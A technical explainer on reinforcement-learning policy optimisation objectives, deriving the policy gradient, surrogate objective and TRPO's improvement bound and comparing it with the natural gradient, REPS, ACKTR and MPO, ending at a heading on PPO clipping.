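# Policy optimisation objectives, from constrained methods to practical heuristics

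## What a policy optimisation objective does and why updates need a limit

A policy optimisation objective is the formula that a reinforcement-learning system maximises when it updates its policy, the rule that gives a probability to each possible action. Engineers use such objectives to train simulated robots, game-playing programs and large language models. Among the best-known methods, TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, 2015) came with a proof that an update improves the policy if the change is small enough. PPO (proximal policy optimisation, 2017) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation, 2024) replaced much of the procedure built around that proof with rules that need less computation. All three methods update the policy using data collected before the update, and those data become less reliable for judging the new policy the further it moves from the old one.

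### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a sequence of steps. At step $t$, the system is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, a single number. The environment then moves to a new state. For a simulated walking robot, the state contains the positions and speeds of the joints, the action is a set of torques, and the reward is mostly forward speed. One run from start to finish is a trajectory, $\tau$, and its return $R(\tau)$ is the sum of its rewards. Researchers working on robots and games usually also multiply a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is just below 1.

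A policy with parameters $\theta$ (the weights of a neural network) assigns probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ to action $a$ in state $s$. The goal is to maximise the expected return, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$, which is the average return over the trajectories $\tau$ that the policy would produce.

Expected return ranks whole policies. Training also needs a score for single actions, and the usual one is the advantage:

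$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards when the policy chooses every action, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity with the first action fixed to $a$. Suppose a model halfway through a maths problem reaches the right answer 40% of the time, and 55% of the time if it factorises next. The advantage of factorising is then $0.55 - 0.40 = 0.15$. The advantage in any state averages to zero over the policy's own choices.

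Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, of his course on post-training, and Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, map these terms onto a language model in the same way:

| Reinforcement learning | Language model |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt plus the tokens (words or word fragments) so far |
| Action | The next token |
| Change of state | Append the token; no randomness |
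| Policy | The model's probabilities for the next token |
| Trajectory | One prompt with one complete response |
| Reward | Usually one score at the end, from a learned reward model or a checking program |
| Discount | None ($\gamma = 1$), since every response ends |

Policy optimisation fits language models well because the environment adds no randomness, and the model can compute the log-probability of a response in one pass by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens. The reward is harder to handle because it is a single number that arrives after perhaps thousands of actions. Some methods therefore treat the entire response as one action, and this choice changes the mathematics.

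### The policy gradient

To improve the policy, a training program needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises expected return fastest. The trouble is that $\theta$ determines which trajectories occur in the first place. Written as a sum, $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$, and its gradient contains $\nabla p_\theta(\tau)$, which is not a probability distribution, so nobody can sample from it. The way out is an identity from the chain rule, $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$. Substituting it turns the gradient back into an average over trajectories:

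$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau) \right]$$

The log-probability of a trajectory is a sum of terms for the starting state, for each action and for each change of state. Only the action terms depend on $\theta$, so the others vanish, and no model of the environment is necessary:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

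One way to optimise a policy is to run it, then make each action taken more likely in proportion to its return. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) named such algorithms REINFORCE and showed that they adjust the weights along the gradient of expected reward.

REINFORCE is right on average and very noisy. If every return lies between 100 and 200, every sampled action gets a push upwards, good or bad, and only the differences between large pushes carry information. Two substitutions reduce the noise without changing the average. One is to drop the rewards that came before an action, since the action cannot have caused them. The other is to subtract a baseline, any number that depends on the state but not on the action. The baseline cancels out because the probabilities in a state sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so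 their gradients sum to zero. With $V^\pi(s)$ as the baseline, the weight on each action becomes its advantage:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ \sum_t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

The true advantages are unknown, and estimating them involves a trade-off between bias and noise. One estimate subtracts the output of a value network, a second network that predicts expected return, from the observed return. This estimate is unbiased but includes the noise of all later events in the trajectory. The one-step estimate, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, is much less noisy but is wrong wherever the value network is wrong. Generalised advantage estimation blends the two with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 (one step) and 1 (the full return). Lambert gives 0.95 as a typical setting for language models. Ivanov (2019) points out in *Modern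 Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that the theoretical guarantee of convergence is lost once a learned network's estimate replaces future reward. GRPO avoids the value network by comparing several responses to the same prompt.

### Reusing data

The policy gradient is an average over trajectories sampled from the current policy. One update changes the policy, so strictly speaking the batch is out of date. Discarding it wastes a lot of computation when each batch requires generating thousands of long responses from a large model.

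Statisticians have a standard correction for samples from the wrong distribution: weight each one by how much more likely it is under the right distribution. If the rollout policy, the policy that generated the data, chose an action 50% of the time and the new policy would choose it 60% of the time, each sample of it should count 1.2 times. That weight is the probability ratio:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

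The exact correction for a whole trajectory is the product of the ratios at all its steps. Ivanov explains that this is close to useless because the product tends to shrink towards zero or explode. A ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 steps gives a product of about 21,000, while a ratio of 0.99 gives about 0.00004. A few trajectories with large products would then dominate the batch.

The practical alternative starts from an exact identity, which Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, take from earlier work by Sham Kakade and John Langford. The gain of a new policy over the old one equals the sum of the *old* policy's advantages along the trajectories of the *new* policy:

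$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{new}}}\left[ \sum_t A^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

(With discounting, each term also carries a factor $\gamma^t$.) The new policy's trajectories do not exist yet. So one pretends that the new policy would visit the same states as the old one, and corrects only the choice of action within each state. The result, up to a constant factor, is the surrogate objective:

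$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t) \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[ \rho_t(\theta)\, A^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s_t,a_t) \right]$$

When the new policy equals the old one, the surrogate has the same gradient as the true expected return, so a small enough step that raises the surrogate also raises the return. The formula does not specify how small the step must be, and nearly all the later methods address this problem.

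### What goes wrong without a limit

Take a single state with two actions, each at probability 0.5 under the rollout policy. A batch holds ten samples of each, and every reward is 0 or 1. The first action succeeds six times and the second four times. The average reward is 0.5, so the estimated advantages are +0.1 and −0.1. If $p$ is the new probability of the first action, the surrogate is

$$0.5 \cdot \frac{p}{0.5} \cdot 0.1 \;+\; 0.5 \cdot \frac{1-p}{0.5} \cdot (-0.1) \;=\; 0.2p - 0.1$$

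This is a straight line that is highest at $p = 1$, so unrestricted maximisation puts all the probability on the first action. It would do the same if the estimated advantages were +0.001 and −0.001.

Now suppose that both actions actually succeed half the time. A gap of two or more successes then appears by chance in about half of all such batches, and the jump to $p = 1$ gains nothing. If the second action is actually better by the same margin, expected reward falls by 0.1, although the surrogate predicted a rise of 0.1. The next batch contains no samples of the second action, so it cannot reveal the mistake. Because the policy now always takes the first action, that action's advantage is zero and learning stops.

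The damage comes from reusing data by taking repeated gradient steps on the same batch. One modest step does not cause it. If $p$ is a logistic function of a single parameter, a step of size 1 moves $p$ from 0.5 to about 0.51. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proposed an early remedy, conservative policy iteration, which mixes the old policy with a small share of the greedy one. Here, a share of 10% would move $p$ to 0.55 and leave plenty of data on both actions.

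If the advantages were exact in every state, the greedy jump would be policy iteration, a classical method that never lowers the return. Noisy estimates remove that guarantee. Problems with many steps add another error, which an example with one state cannot show, because a new policy reaches different states. If a language model changes how it opens its answers, it will spend the rest of each answer in contexts that are rare or absent in the old batch, but the surrogate still weights contexts by how often the old policy reached them. *Safe Policy Iteration*, a study of conservative updates, explains that keeping the new policy close to the old one helps because similar policies visit similar states, which makes one policy's action values a good guide to the other.

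*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of limiting updates on seven simulated robot tasks, with three training runs on each. Scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The surrogate with no limit averaged −0.39, while the best version, which used PPO's clipping, averaged 0.82. Very poor results on one task, a running "half cheetah", pulled the unlimited average below the random policy's score, so the exact figure means little. But all ten settings with a limit, covering three types of limit, averaged between 0.62 and 0.82, so on these tasks having some limit mattered a good deal more than which one was used.

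### Measuring how far a policy has moved

A limit needs a measure of distance between two sets of probabilities, $p$ and $q$, over the same actions. Two measures recur. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or the amount of probability that has moved:

$$D_{\text{TV}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) is the average log-ratio of the two, with the average taken under the first:

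$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

If the old policy is (0.5, 0.5) and the new one is (0.9, 0.1), the total variation distance between them is 0.4. The KL divergence from old to new is $0.5 \log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \log(0.5/0.1)$, about 0.51 with natural logarithms, while the divergence from new to old is about 0.37. The direction matters most at the extreme, when the new policy is (1, 0), as in the greedy jump. The divergence from old to new is then infinite, because the new policy gives zero probability to an action the old policy could take, but the divergence from new to old is only 0.69. Any finite cap on the old-to-new divergence therefore rules out the jump.

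The square of the total variation distance never exceeds the KL divergence (here 0.16 against 0.51 or 0.37), so a cap on KL also limits how much probability can move. Both formulas describe a single state, so a limit on a whole policy must also specify whether it applies in every state or only on average, and these two limits can be very different.

### Close to what?

Language-model training often uses two limits at once, and they are easy to confuse because both may take the form of a KL divergence. One keeps the new policy close to the rollout policy, so that the surrogate remains reasonably reliable during the update. The current policy becomes the rollout policy with each new batch, so the reference point for this limit changes throughout training. The other limit keeps the model close to the reference model, a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began, so that the model retains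 its earlier behaviour. Without this second limit, a model can drift towards degenerate or repetitive text that scores well with a flawed reward model.

Lambert calls the two "not redundant", and the two-action case shows why. Twenty updates that each raise an action's probability by 0.02 are individually small, but together they raise it from 0.5 to 0.9. Conversely, if the reference model gives an action a probability of 0.5 and the current policy gives it 0.3, a single update to 0.7 leaves the policy exactly as close to the reference as before, even though it changes the probability by 0.4 based on one batch.

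The two limits also exist for different reasons, so developers can remove one and keep the other. When a program checks the answers, as in mathematics or code, the reward has fewer flaws for the model to exploit, and Lambert reports that developers often weaken or remove the tie to the reference model. That change does not justify larger updates on old data.

### Principled and heuristic

Papers in this field use "principled" freely. The word is useful only if it stands for specific properties that readers can check, and three questions cover most of them.

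The surrogate objective and the expected return have the same gradient at the current policy, but this guarantees improvement only for sufficiently small steps, without specifying how small. A more useful theorem gives a lower bound on the new policy's expected return for a step of known size. TRPO has such a theorem. PPO's clipped objective is a lower bound on the surrogate, which may itself be far from the true return.

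Even the rigorous methods do not fully enforce the conditions in their theorems. TRPO's theorem concerns the largest divergence in any state, but the algorithm limits the average divergence because a separate constraint for every state is impractical. The theorem also assumes exact advantages, which neural networks only approximate. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) warns that approximation errors can corrupt policy updates even with unlimited data. According to the paper, conservative policy iteration still had no version that kept its guarantee at every step when values were approximate.

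A guarantee can be true but too loose to be informative at the settings people use. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a theorem that an update will lower the return by at most 40 rules nothing out. A small enough step always makes the bound informative, but training may then be very slow. Schulman and colleagues found with TRPO that the penalty their theory recommended made the steps very small, so they set a fixed limit on the divergence instead and relied on experiments to show that it worked.

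A method is principled to the extent that the answers to these questions are yes. A heuristic is a rule people keep because it does well in tests, whether or not the theory covers it. By that standard, TRPO as people run it is already partly heuristic.

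## The improvement bound and the constrained update of TRPO

TRPO's theorem bounds the gap between the surrogate objective and the true gain in return by a constant times the square of the change in the policy. Schulman and colleagues built it on Kakade and Langford's two results from 2002, an exact identity for the gain of a new policy and a bound for one special kind of update.

### What the surrogate leaves out

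The identity, which sums the old policy's advantages along the new policy's trajectories, is often called the performance difference lemma. Its proof starts from the advantage of an action, which is the average of $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ over the possible next states, where $V$ is the old policy's value function. In the sum of these terms along a trajectory, each discounted by $\gamma^t$, every $V$ after the first appears twice with opposite signs, so only the discounted rewards and $-V(s_0)$ remain. The discounted rewards average to $J(\pi_{\text{new}})$ over the new policy's trajectories, and $V(s_0)$ averages to $J(\pi_{\text{old}})$ over starting states.

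It follows that a new policy cannot have a lower return if its expected advantage is zero or better in every state, whichever states it visits. With estimated advantages there will nearly always be some states where the expected advantage is negative, and then the result depends on how often the new policy reaches them. The surrogate uses the old policy's visits instead:

$$L(\pi_{\text{new}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[ \sum_t \gamma^t \rho_t\, A^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

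In this form, the surrogate sums over the whole trajectory, so it is in the same units as the return. It is zero for the old policy.

A two-step task shows the size of the error. The old policy always goes left, which ends the task with reward 0. Going right leads to a room with a safe action (reward 0) and an unsafe one (reward −1), and the old policy would always choose the safe one. Suppose the new policy goes right with probability $\alpha$ and then picks the unsafe action with probability $\alpha$. Its return is $-\alpha^2$, but the surrogate is zero because the old policy never enters the room. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the surrogate misses a loss of 0.01, and if $\alpha$ is 0.2, it misses 0.04. The error requires two deviations, one to reach an unfamiliar state and one to act differently there, so it grows with the square of the change.

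### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford proved a bound of this kind for their mixtures, in which the greedy policy $\pi'$ has a share $\alpha$:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a \mid s)$$

In the slightly weaker form that Schulman and colleagues use, the bound is

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{2\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

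where $\epsilon$ is the largest expected advantage of the greedy policy in any state, ignoring sign. For a mixture, the surrogate is exactly proportional to $\alpha$. The gain therefore shrinks in proportion to $\alpha$ while the penalty shrinks with its square, and some small enough $\alpha$ always gives a guaranteed improvement as long as the greedy policy has a positive average advantage.

The paper also derives a value for $\alpha$. Returns are rescaled to lie between 0 and $R$, and $\mathbb{A}$ is the greedy policy's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits. Setting $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/4R$ then guarantees a gain of at least $\mathbb{A}^2/8R$. If $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\mathbb{A} = 0.1$, the new policy follows the greedy one 0.025% of the time, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. The algorithm stops once the greedy policy's advantage is too small.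 Kakade and Langford prove that it computes a new greedy policy at most $72R^2/\varepsilon^2$ times, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. With $R = 1$ and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is 7,200.

These guarantees account for sampling error, since the paper specifies how many trajectories each estimate needs for the whole run to succeed with a chosen probability. They require restarting the task from states drawn from a chosen distribution, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible on a physical robot.

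Mixtures are hard to store because after 1,000 updates the policy is a weighted blend of 1,001 policies, which in general no single network of the original size can reproduce. Schulman and colleagues call mixtures "unwieldy and restrictive in practice" and wanted a bound that applies to any change to a network's weights.

### The bound for arbitrary policies

TRPO's Theorem 1 replaces the mixing share with the total variation distance. Let $\alpha$ be the largest such distance between the old and new policies in any state, and let $\epsilon$ now be the largest advantage of any action in any state, again ignoring sign. Then

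$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

The proof runs both policies side by side with shared randomness. If no more than a share $\alpha$ of the probability has moved in any state, it is possible to pair their choices so that, in the same state, they pick the same action with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The old policy's advantages average to zero over its own choices, so the new policy's expected advantage in a state comes only from the occasions when the two disagree. It is at most $2\alpha\epsilon$. The two policies can be in different states at step $t$ only if they have already disagreed, and the probability of that is at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. Together these facts limit the surrogate's error at step $t$ to $4\epsilon\alpha\,(1-(1-\alpha)^t)$. Summing over all steps with the discount gives

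$$\frac{4\alpha^2\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))}$$

and rounding the denominator down to $(1-\gamma)^2$ gives the theorem.

KL divergence is easier to work with than total variation distance for neural-network policies. Since the squared total variation distance never exceeds the KL divergence, the theorem implies

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C\, D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_{\text{new}}), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

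where $D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}$ is the largest divergence in any state.

Each update chooses the policy that maximises the right-hand side of the bound. The old policy scores exactly zero, because its surrogate and its divergence from itself are both zero, so the maximum is at least zero. The true gain is at least as large as this maximum. Repeating the update therefore produces a sequence of policies whose return never falls, provided that the advantages are exact and the maximisation succeeds. Optimisation researchers call this method minorisation-maximisation, because it maximises a lower bound (a "minorising" function) that touches the true objective at the current point.

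### The size of a guaranteed step

Schulman and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 in their experiments. Take that value and suppose that no advantage exceeds 1. Then

$$C = \frac{4 \times 1 \times 0.99}{0.01^2} = 39{,}600$$

A surrogate gain of 0.1 offsets the penalty only if the KL divergence stays below about 0.0000025 in every state. If a policy chooses each of two actions with probability 50%, the update can raise the probability of one of them to about 50.1%.

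The same experiments used a limit of 0.01, which is about 4,000 times larger and allows a shift from 50% to 57%. At that limit, the penalty is 396. If each reward is at most 1, the discounted rewards sum to at most $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so no surrogate gain could offset this penalty.

Part of the gap comes from loose algebra. Pinsker's inequality, a sharper relation between the two distances, bounds the squared total variation distance by half the KL divergence, which halves $C$. Rounding the denominator in the last line of the proof loosens the bound much more once $\alpha$ is well above $1-\gamma$. With Pinsker's inequality and without the rounding, a KL divergence of 0.01 in every state limits the surrogate's error to about 25, compared with 396 under the published constant. That is still large for a single update. If the return rose from 0 to 100 over 200 updates, the number in the robot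 experiments, the average gain would be 0.5 per update.

The rest of the penalty reflects long horizons. A discount of 0.99 spreads weight over roughly 100 steps. The penalty grows with the square of this horizon because one early deviation can affect every later state, and each of those states can add its own error. At a discount of 0.9, the constant falls to 360. Text generation usually has no discount, so the length of the response serves as the horizon.

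### Three departures from the theorem

TRPO maximises the same surrogate with a different restriction:

$$\max_\theta\; L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big) \right] \le \delta$$

Schulman and colleagues list three differences between TRPO and their theory: a fixed limit replaces the penalty, the average divergence replaces the largest, and the analysis ignores errors in the advantages. They chose a limit rather than a smaller penalty coefficient because the coefficient was hard to set reliably. This choice gives up the formal guarantee, and it also changes how the step size behaves. The policy normally moves the full permitted distance whether the expected gain is large or tiny, whereas with a penalty a small expected gain produces a small step.

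"Trust Region Policy Optimization" calls averaging the KL divergence over states a "heuristic approximation". The average can stay small even when the policy changes a lot in one state. If a state accounts for 1% of visits and the policy changes nowhere else, a limit of 0.01 on the average permits a divergence of 1 in that state, enough to raise an action's probability from 50% to about 96%.

Schulman and colleagues remark that Kakade and Langford's treatment of errors in the advantages would carry over. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) derives a bound for arbitrary advantage estimates. It adds a penalty of twice the largest advantage error in a state for each unit of probability moved there. Both the penalty and the gain are proportional to the change in the policy, so shortening the step does not help. In the example with two equally likely actions and estimated advantages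 of +0.1 and −0.1, the guarantee disappears at every step size once the error can reach 0.1, because the action that looks better may then be the worse one. A trust region limits the damage from wrong advantages but cannot make a step in the wrong direction improve the policy.

### A guarantee for the average limit

Achiam also found a bound that uses average divergence, and Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, a paper mainly about limits on unwanted costs, developed it further. For the exact solution of a problem like TRPO's, they prove

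$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the new policy's largest absolute expected advantage in any state. The surrogate cannot be negative at the solution, because the old policy satisfies the limit and has a surrogate value of zero. The surrogate's error is at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average total variation distance, and by Pinsker's inequality that distance is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Substituting this bound gives the formula, since $2\sqrt{\delta/2} = \sqrt{2\delta}$. The 2017 paper measures KL from new to old, while the 2016 paper measures it from old to new, as TRPO does. The formula is the same in both because total variation distance is symmetric.

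With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the permitted loss is $0.141 \times 0.99 / 0.0001$, or about 1,400. If returns lie between 0 and 100, no update can reduce the return by more than 100, so the guarantee is uninformative. Reducing the permitted loss to 100 would require $\delta$ to be about $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and reducing it to 1 would require about $5 \times 10^{-9}$.

Setting $\epsilon$ to 1 is pessimistic if the policy barely changes in any state, because the expected advantage is then small everywhere. The average limit does not ensure this, since the policy can still change a great deal in a rare state. Achiam and colleagues argue that their result makes the choice of trust region "principled" where it had been heuristic. The result shows that the worst possible loss shrinks to zero as $\delta$ does, which nobody had shown for the average limit, but it offers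 no protection at the settings people use. They also give a penalised update that never lowers the return, but set it aside for the reason given in the TRPO paper, that the steps might be too small with a discount near 1.

### One update, step by step

A TRPO update begins by collecting data. The simplest scheme runs the current policy and scores each action by the discounted rewards that followed it. A second scheme, "vine", resets the simulator to selected states, tries several actions from each, and follows each action with a short run, using the same random numbers for all runs from a given state. Vine gives much less noisy comparisons between actions, but it needs many more simulator calls and a simulator that can be reset to any state.

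The program then computes $g$, the gradient of the surrogate. A plain gradient step would move the weights along $g$, but equal changes in the weights can have very different effects on the probabilities. TRPO measures the effect with the Fisher information matrix $F$, which contains the second derivatives of the average KL divergence. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights,

$$\bar{D}_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^{\!\top} F \Delta$$

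There are no lower-order terms because the divergence is zero, and at its minimum, when nothing has changed. Treating the surrogate as a straight line with slope $g$ leaves a problem with an exact solution:

$$\Delta = \beta s, \qquad s = F^{-1} g, \qquad \beta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{s^{\!\top} F s}}$$

The vector $s$ is the direction and $\beta$ stretches it until the approximate divergence equals $\delta$.

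Computing $F^{-1}$ directly is impractical for large networks. The walking robot's network had 8,206 weights, so $F$ had about 67 million entries, and a network with a billion weights would need $10^{18}$. The conjugate gradient method instead solves $Fs = g$ approximately by repeatedly multiplying $F$ by a vector. Software can compute each product without storing $F$, using about as much computation as one gradient. Schulman and colleagues found that ten iterations were enough. Ten products on the full batch would take more than 90% of the computation, so they used a tenth of the data for these products, which reduced the computation for all ten to about that of one gradient.

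Finally, a line search checks the step against the surrogate and the divergence themselves, because the step was computed from a linear approximation of the first and a quadratic approximation of the second. The search starts at the full length $\beta$ and shrinks the step until the surrogate improves and the divergence is within the limit. Without the search, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that ruined the policy. The search uses the batch already collected, so it cannot detect a fall in the true return.

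In the two-action example, the policy has one parameter, its first action has probability 0.5, and the estimated advantages are ±0.1. The gradient is 0.05 and $F$ is 0.25, so $s = 0.2$. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\beta$ is about 1.41 and the parameter moves by 0.28. The first action's probability rises to 0.57, whereas unrestricted maximisation would have raised it to 1. The actual divergence is just under 0.01. If the estimated advantages were ±0.001, the gradient would be 100 times smaller and $\beta$ 100 times larger, so the probability would still rise to 0.57. TRPO limits how far a noisy batch can move the policy, but it does not take shorter steps when the evidence is weak.

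The line search matters more when action probabilities are near 0 or 1. Suppose the first action has probability 0.99 and the batch favours the second. The formula's step lowers 0.99 to 0.96, and the actual divergence is about 0.017, well over the limit. Halving the step reduces the divergence to about 0.003.

### The natural policy gradient

*A Natural Policy Gradient* (Kakade, 2001) proposed the direction $F^{-1}g$ fourteen years before TRPO. Kakade's motivation was that the ordinary gradient depends on an arbitrary choice of units, so multiplying a parameter by ten changes the direction of the step. The natural gradient instead measures the length of a step by its effect on action probabilities. Kakade also proved that it moves the policy towards the action with the highest value under a fitted linear approximation, while the ordinary gradient may only move it towards an action with above-average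 value.

His experiments show how much the direction can matter. In a small control problem with rescaled parameters, the natural gradient reached the same cost about 1,000 times faster than the ordinary gradient. In a task with two states, the ordinary gradient first learned to stay in the less rewarding state, and visits to the other state fell from 20% to one in ten million. The natural gradient cut the time to the best policy by a factor of $10^7$. Both tests used exact gradients, so they had no sampling noise. In the third test, Tetris, which used sampled games, a greedy method improved quickly and then got much worse, while the natural gradient kept improving. In a smaller version of the game, the ordinary gradient eventually caught up, which suggests that the main benefit was speed.

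The natural gradient update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{\lambda} F^{-1} g$$

with a multiplier $1/\lambda$ that the user fixes in advance. TRPO follows the same direction but recomputes the length for every batch and then enforces the limit. With the multiplier set to 1 and advantages of ±0.1, the natural gradient raises the probability in the two-action example from 0.5 to 0.55. If the rewards are ten times larger, it raises it to 0.88, with a divergence of about 0.43. The natural gradient therefore responds to the strength of the evidence, which TRPO does not, but a multiplier that suits one stage of training can be far too large at another. Kakade noted that adding a line search would guarantee improvement.

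Schulman and colleagues point out that several classical methods maximise the same surrogate under different limits. Policy iteration places no limit on the update. The ordinary policy gradient limits the squared change in the weights, and the natural gradient limits a quadratic approximation to the KL divergence.

### Other ways to solve the constrained problem

REPS (relative entropy policy search, 2010), which preceded TRPO, limits the change in the joint distribution of states and actions, whereas TRPO limits only the change in how actions are chosen within each state. The joint limit directly restricts the shift towards unfamiliar states, which is the surrogate's weakness. REPS multiplies the old probability of each state-action pair by an exponential function of an advantage-like score, and every update needs an inner optimisation to find the right scale for that exponential. Schulman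 and colleagues considered this inner loop computationally demanding and presented its absence from TRPO as an improvement.

ACKTR (actor-critic using Kronecker-factored trust region, 2017) keeps the natural gradient direction but computes it differently. It approximates each layer's part of $F$ as a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, which are easier to invert, and keeps running estimates of them during training, so it doesn't need the conjugate gradient loop. ACKTR then scales the step to keep the estimated KL divergence within a limit, but this estimate relies on the approximation, and there is no line search to check the result.

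MPO (maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, 2018) updates the policy in two steps. It first computes improved action probabilities, the targets, for a set of sampled states by multiplying the old probabilities by $\exp(Q/\eta)$ and rescaling them to sum to 1. The temperature $\eta$ is set to keep the targets within a chosen KL divergence of the old policy. MPO then trains the network to imitate the targets, as in supervised learning, under a second KL limit. In the two-action example with a limit of 0.01, the targets are again about 0.57 and 0.43. MPO learns its action values from stored past experience, so it can reuse old data much more heavily than TRPO, but it depends on the accuracy of those learned values.

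### The experimental evidence for TRPO

Schulman and colleagues tested TRPO on balancing a pole on a cart and on controlling three simulated robots (a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker). They averaged results over five runs of each algorithm. For the robot tasks, the limit was 0.01 and the networks had between 364 and 8,206 weights. Both versions of TRPO, the simple scheme and vine, solved every task and found the best solutions.

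TRPO and the natural gradient share an update direction, so comparing them isolates the effect of enforcing the limit. The natural gradient did well on the pole and the swimmer but did not move the hopper or the walker forward. Schulman and colleagues tried multipliers in steps of a factor of three and reported the one with the best final result, so careless tuning did not cause the failure. This is the paper's strongest evidence that constraining each update is more reliable than using a fixed multiplier, although it rests on two robots and five runs.

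The evidence for replacing the maximum divergence with the average is weaker. The maximum version was practical only on the pole task, which used a linear policy with six parameters. It learned slightly more slowly than the average version, and Schulman and colleagues concluded that the two limits have a similar effect. In a large network, the average limit could fail if the policy changed sharply in one rare state and stayed the same elsewhere, but a six-parameter policy has little room to change in this way.

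For the Atari games, they trained networks with 33,500 weights on raw screen images, with one run per game:

| Game | Human expert | Deep Q-learning | TRPO, simple scheme | TRPO, vine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7,456 | 4,092 | 1,425 | 860 |
| Breakout | 31 | 168 | 10.8 | 34.2 |
| Enduro | 368 | 470 | 535 | 431 |
| Pong | −3 | 20 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Q\*bert | 18,900 | 1,952 | 1,974 | 7,733 |
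| Seaquest | 28,010 | 1,705 | 1,909 | 788 |
| Space Invaders | 3,690 | 581 | 568 | 450 |

The simple scheme beat deep Q-learning, an earlier method that learns action values, on four of the seven games, and vine beat it on two. Another earlier method, which trained a network to imitate a planning program, beat both versions of TRPO on all seven. Scores varied substantially from run to run and the paper gives no error estimates, so small differences in the table don't show which method is better. The results do show that TRPO worked on image input without redesign.

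### Cost and complexity

Schulman and colleagues describe the conjugate gradient and line search together as "only slightly more expensive than computing the gradient itself". But in the 2017 paper that introduced PPO, Schulman and his co-authors describe TRPO as relatively complicated and as incompatible with networks that contain noise, such as dropout, or that share parameters between the policy and the value network.

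Both descriptions can be accurate because the earlier one concerns the amount of arithmetic per update for small networks, with the matrix products computed on a tenth of the data, while the later one concerns the code engineers have to write and the networks they can use.

TRPO conflicts with dropout because of how it measures policy change. Dropout switches off random units during training, so the same weights give different action probabilities from one pass to the next. The KL divergence between two passes is therefore above zero even when the policy has not changed, and with a limit of 0.01 this noise can decide whether the line search accepts a step. Engineers could keep the same units switched off throughout the update, but this would require more code.

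Sharing layers between the policy and the value network causes a different problem for TRPO. Training must also improve the value predictions, but TRPO computes its step from only the surrogate and the policy's KL divergence, so a step can satisfy the limit on action probabilities and still make the value predictions worse. Adding the value error to the gradient changes the step's direction, and the step no longer solves TRPO's constrained problem. Ordinary gradient optimisers can handle a sum of several losses without special treatment, and PPO's objective was designed to work with them.

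## Ratio clipping in PPO

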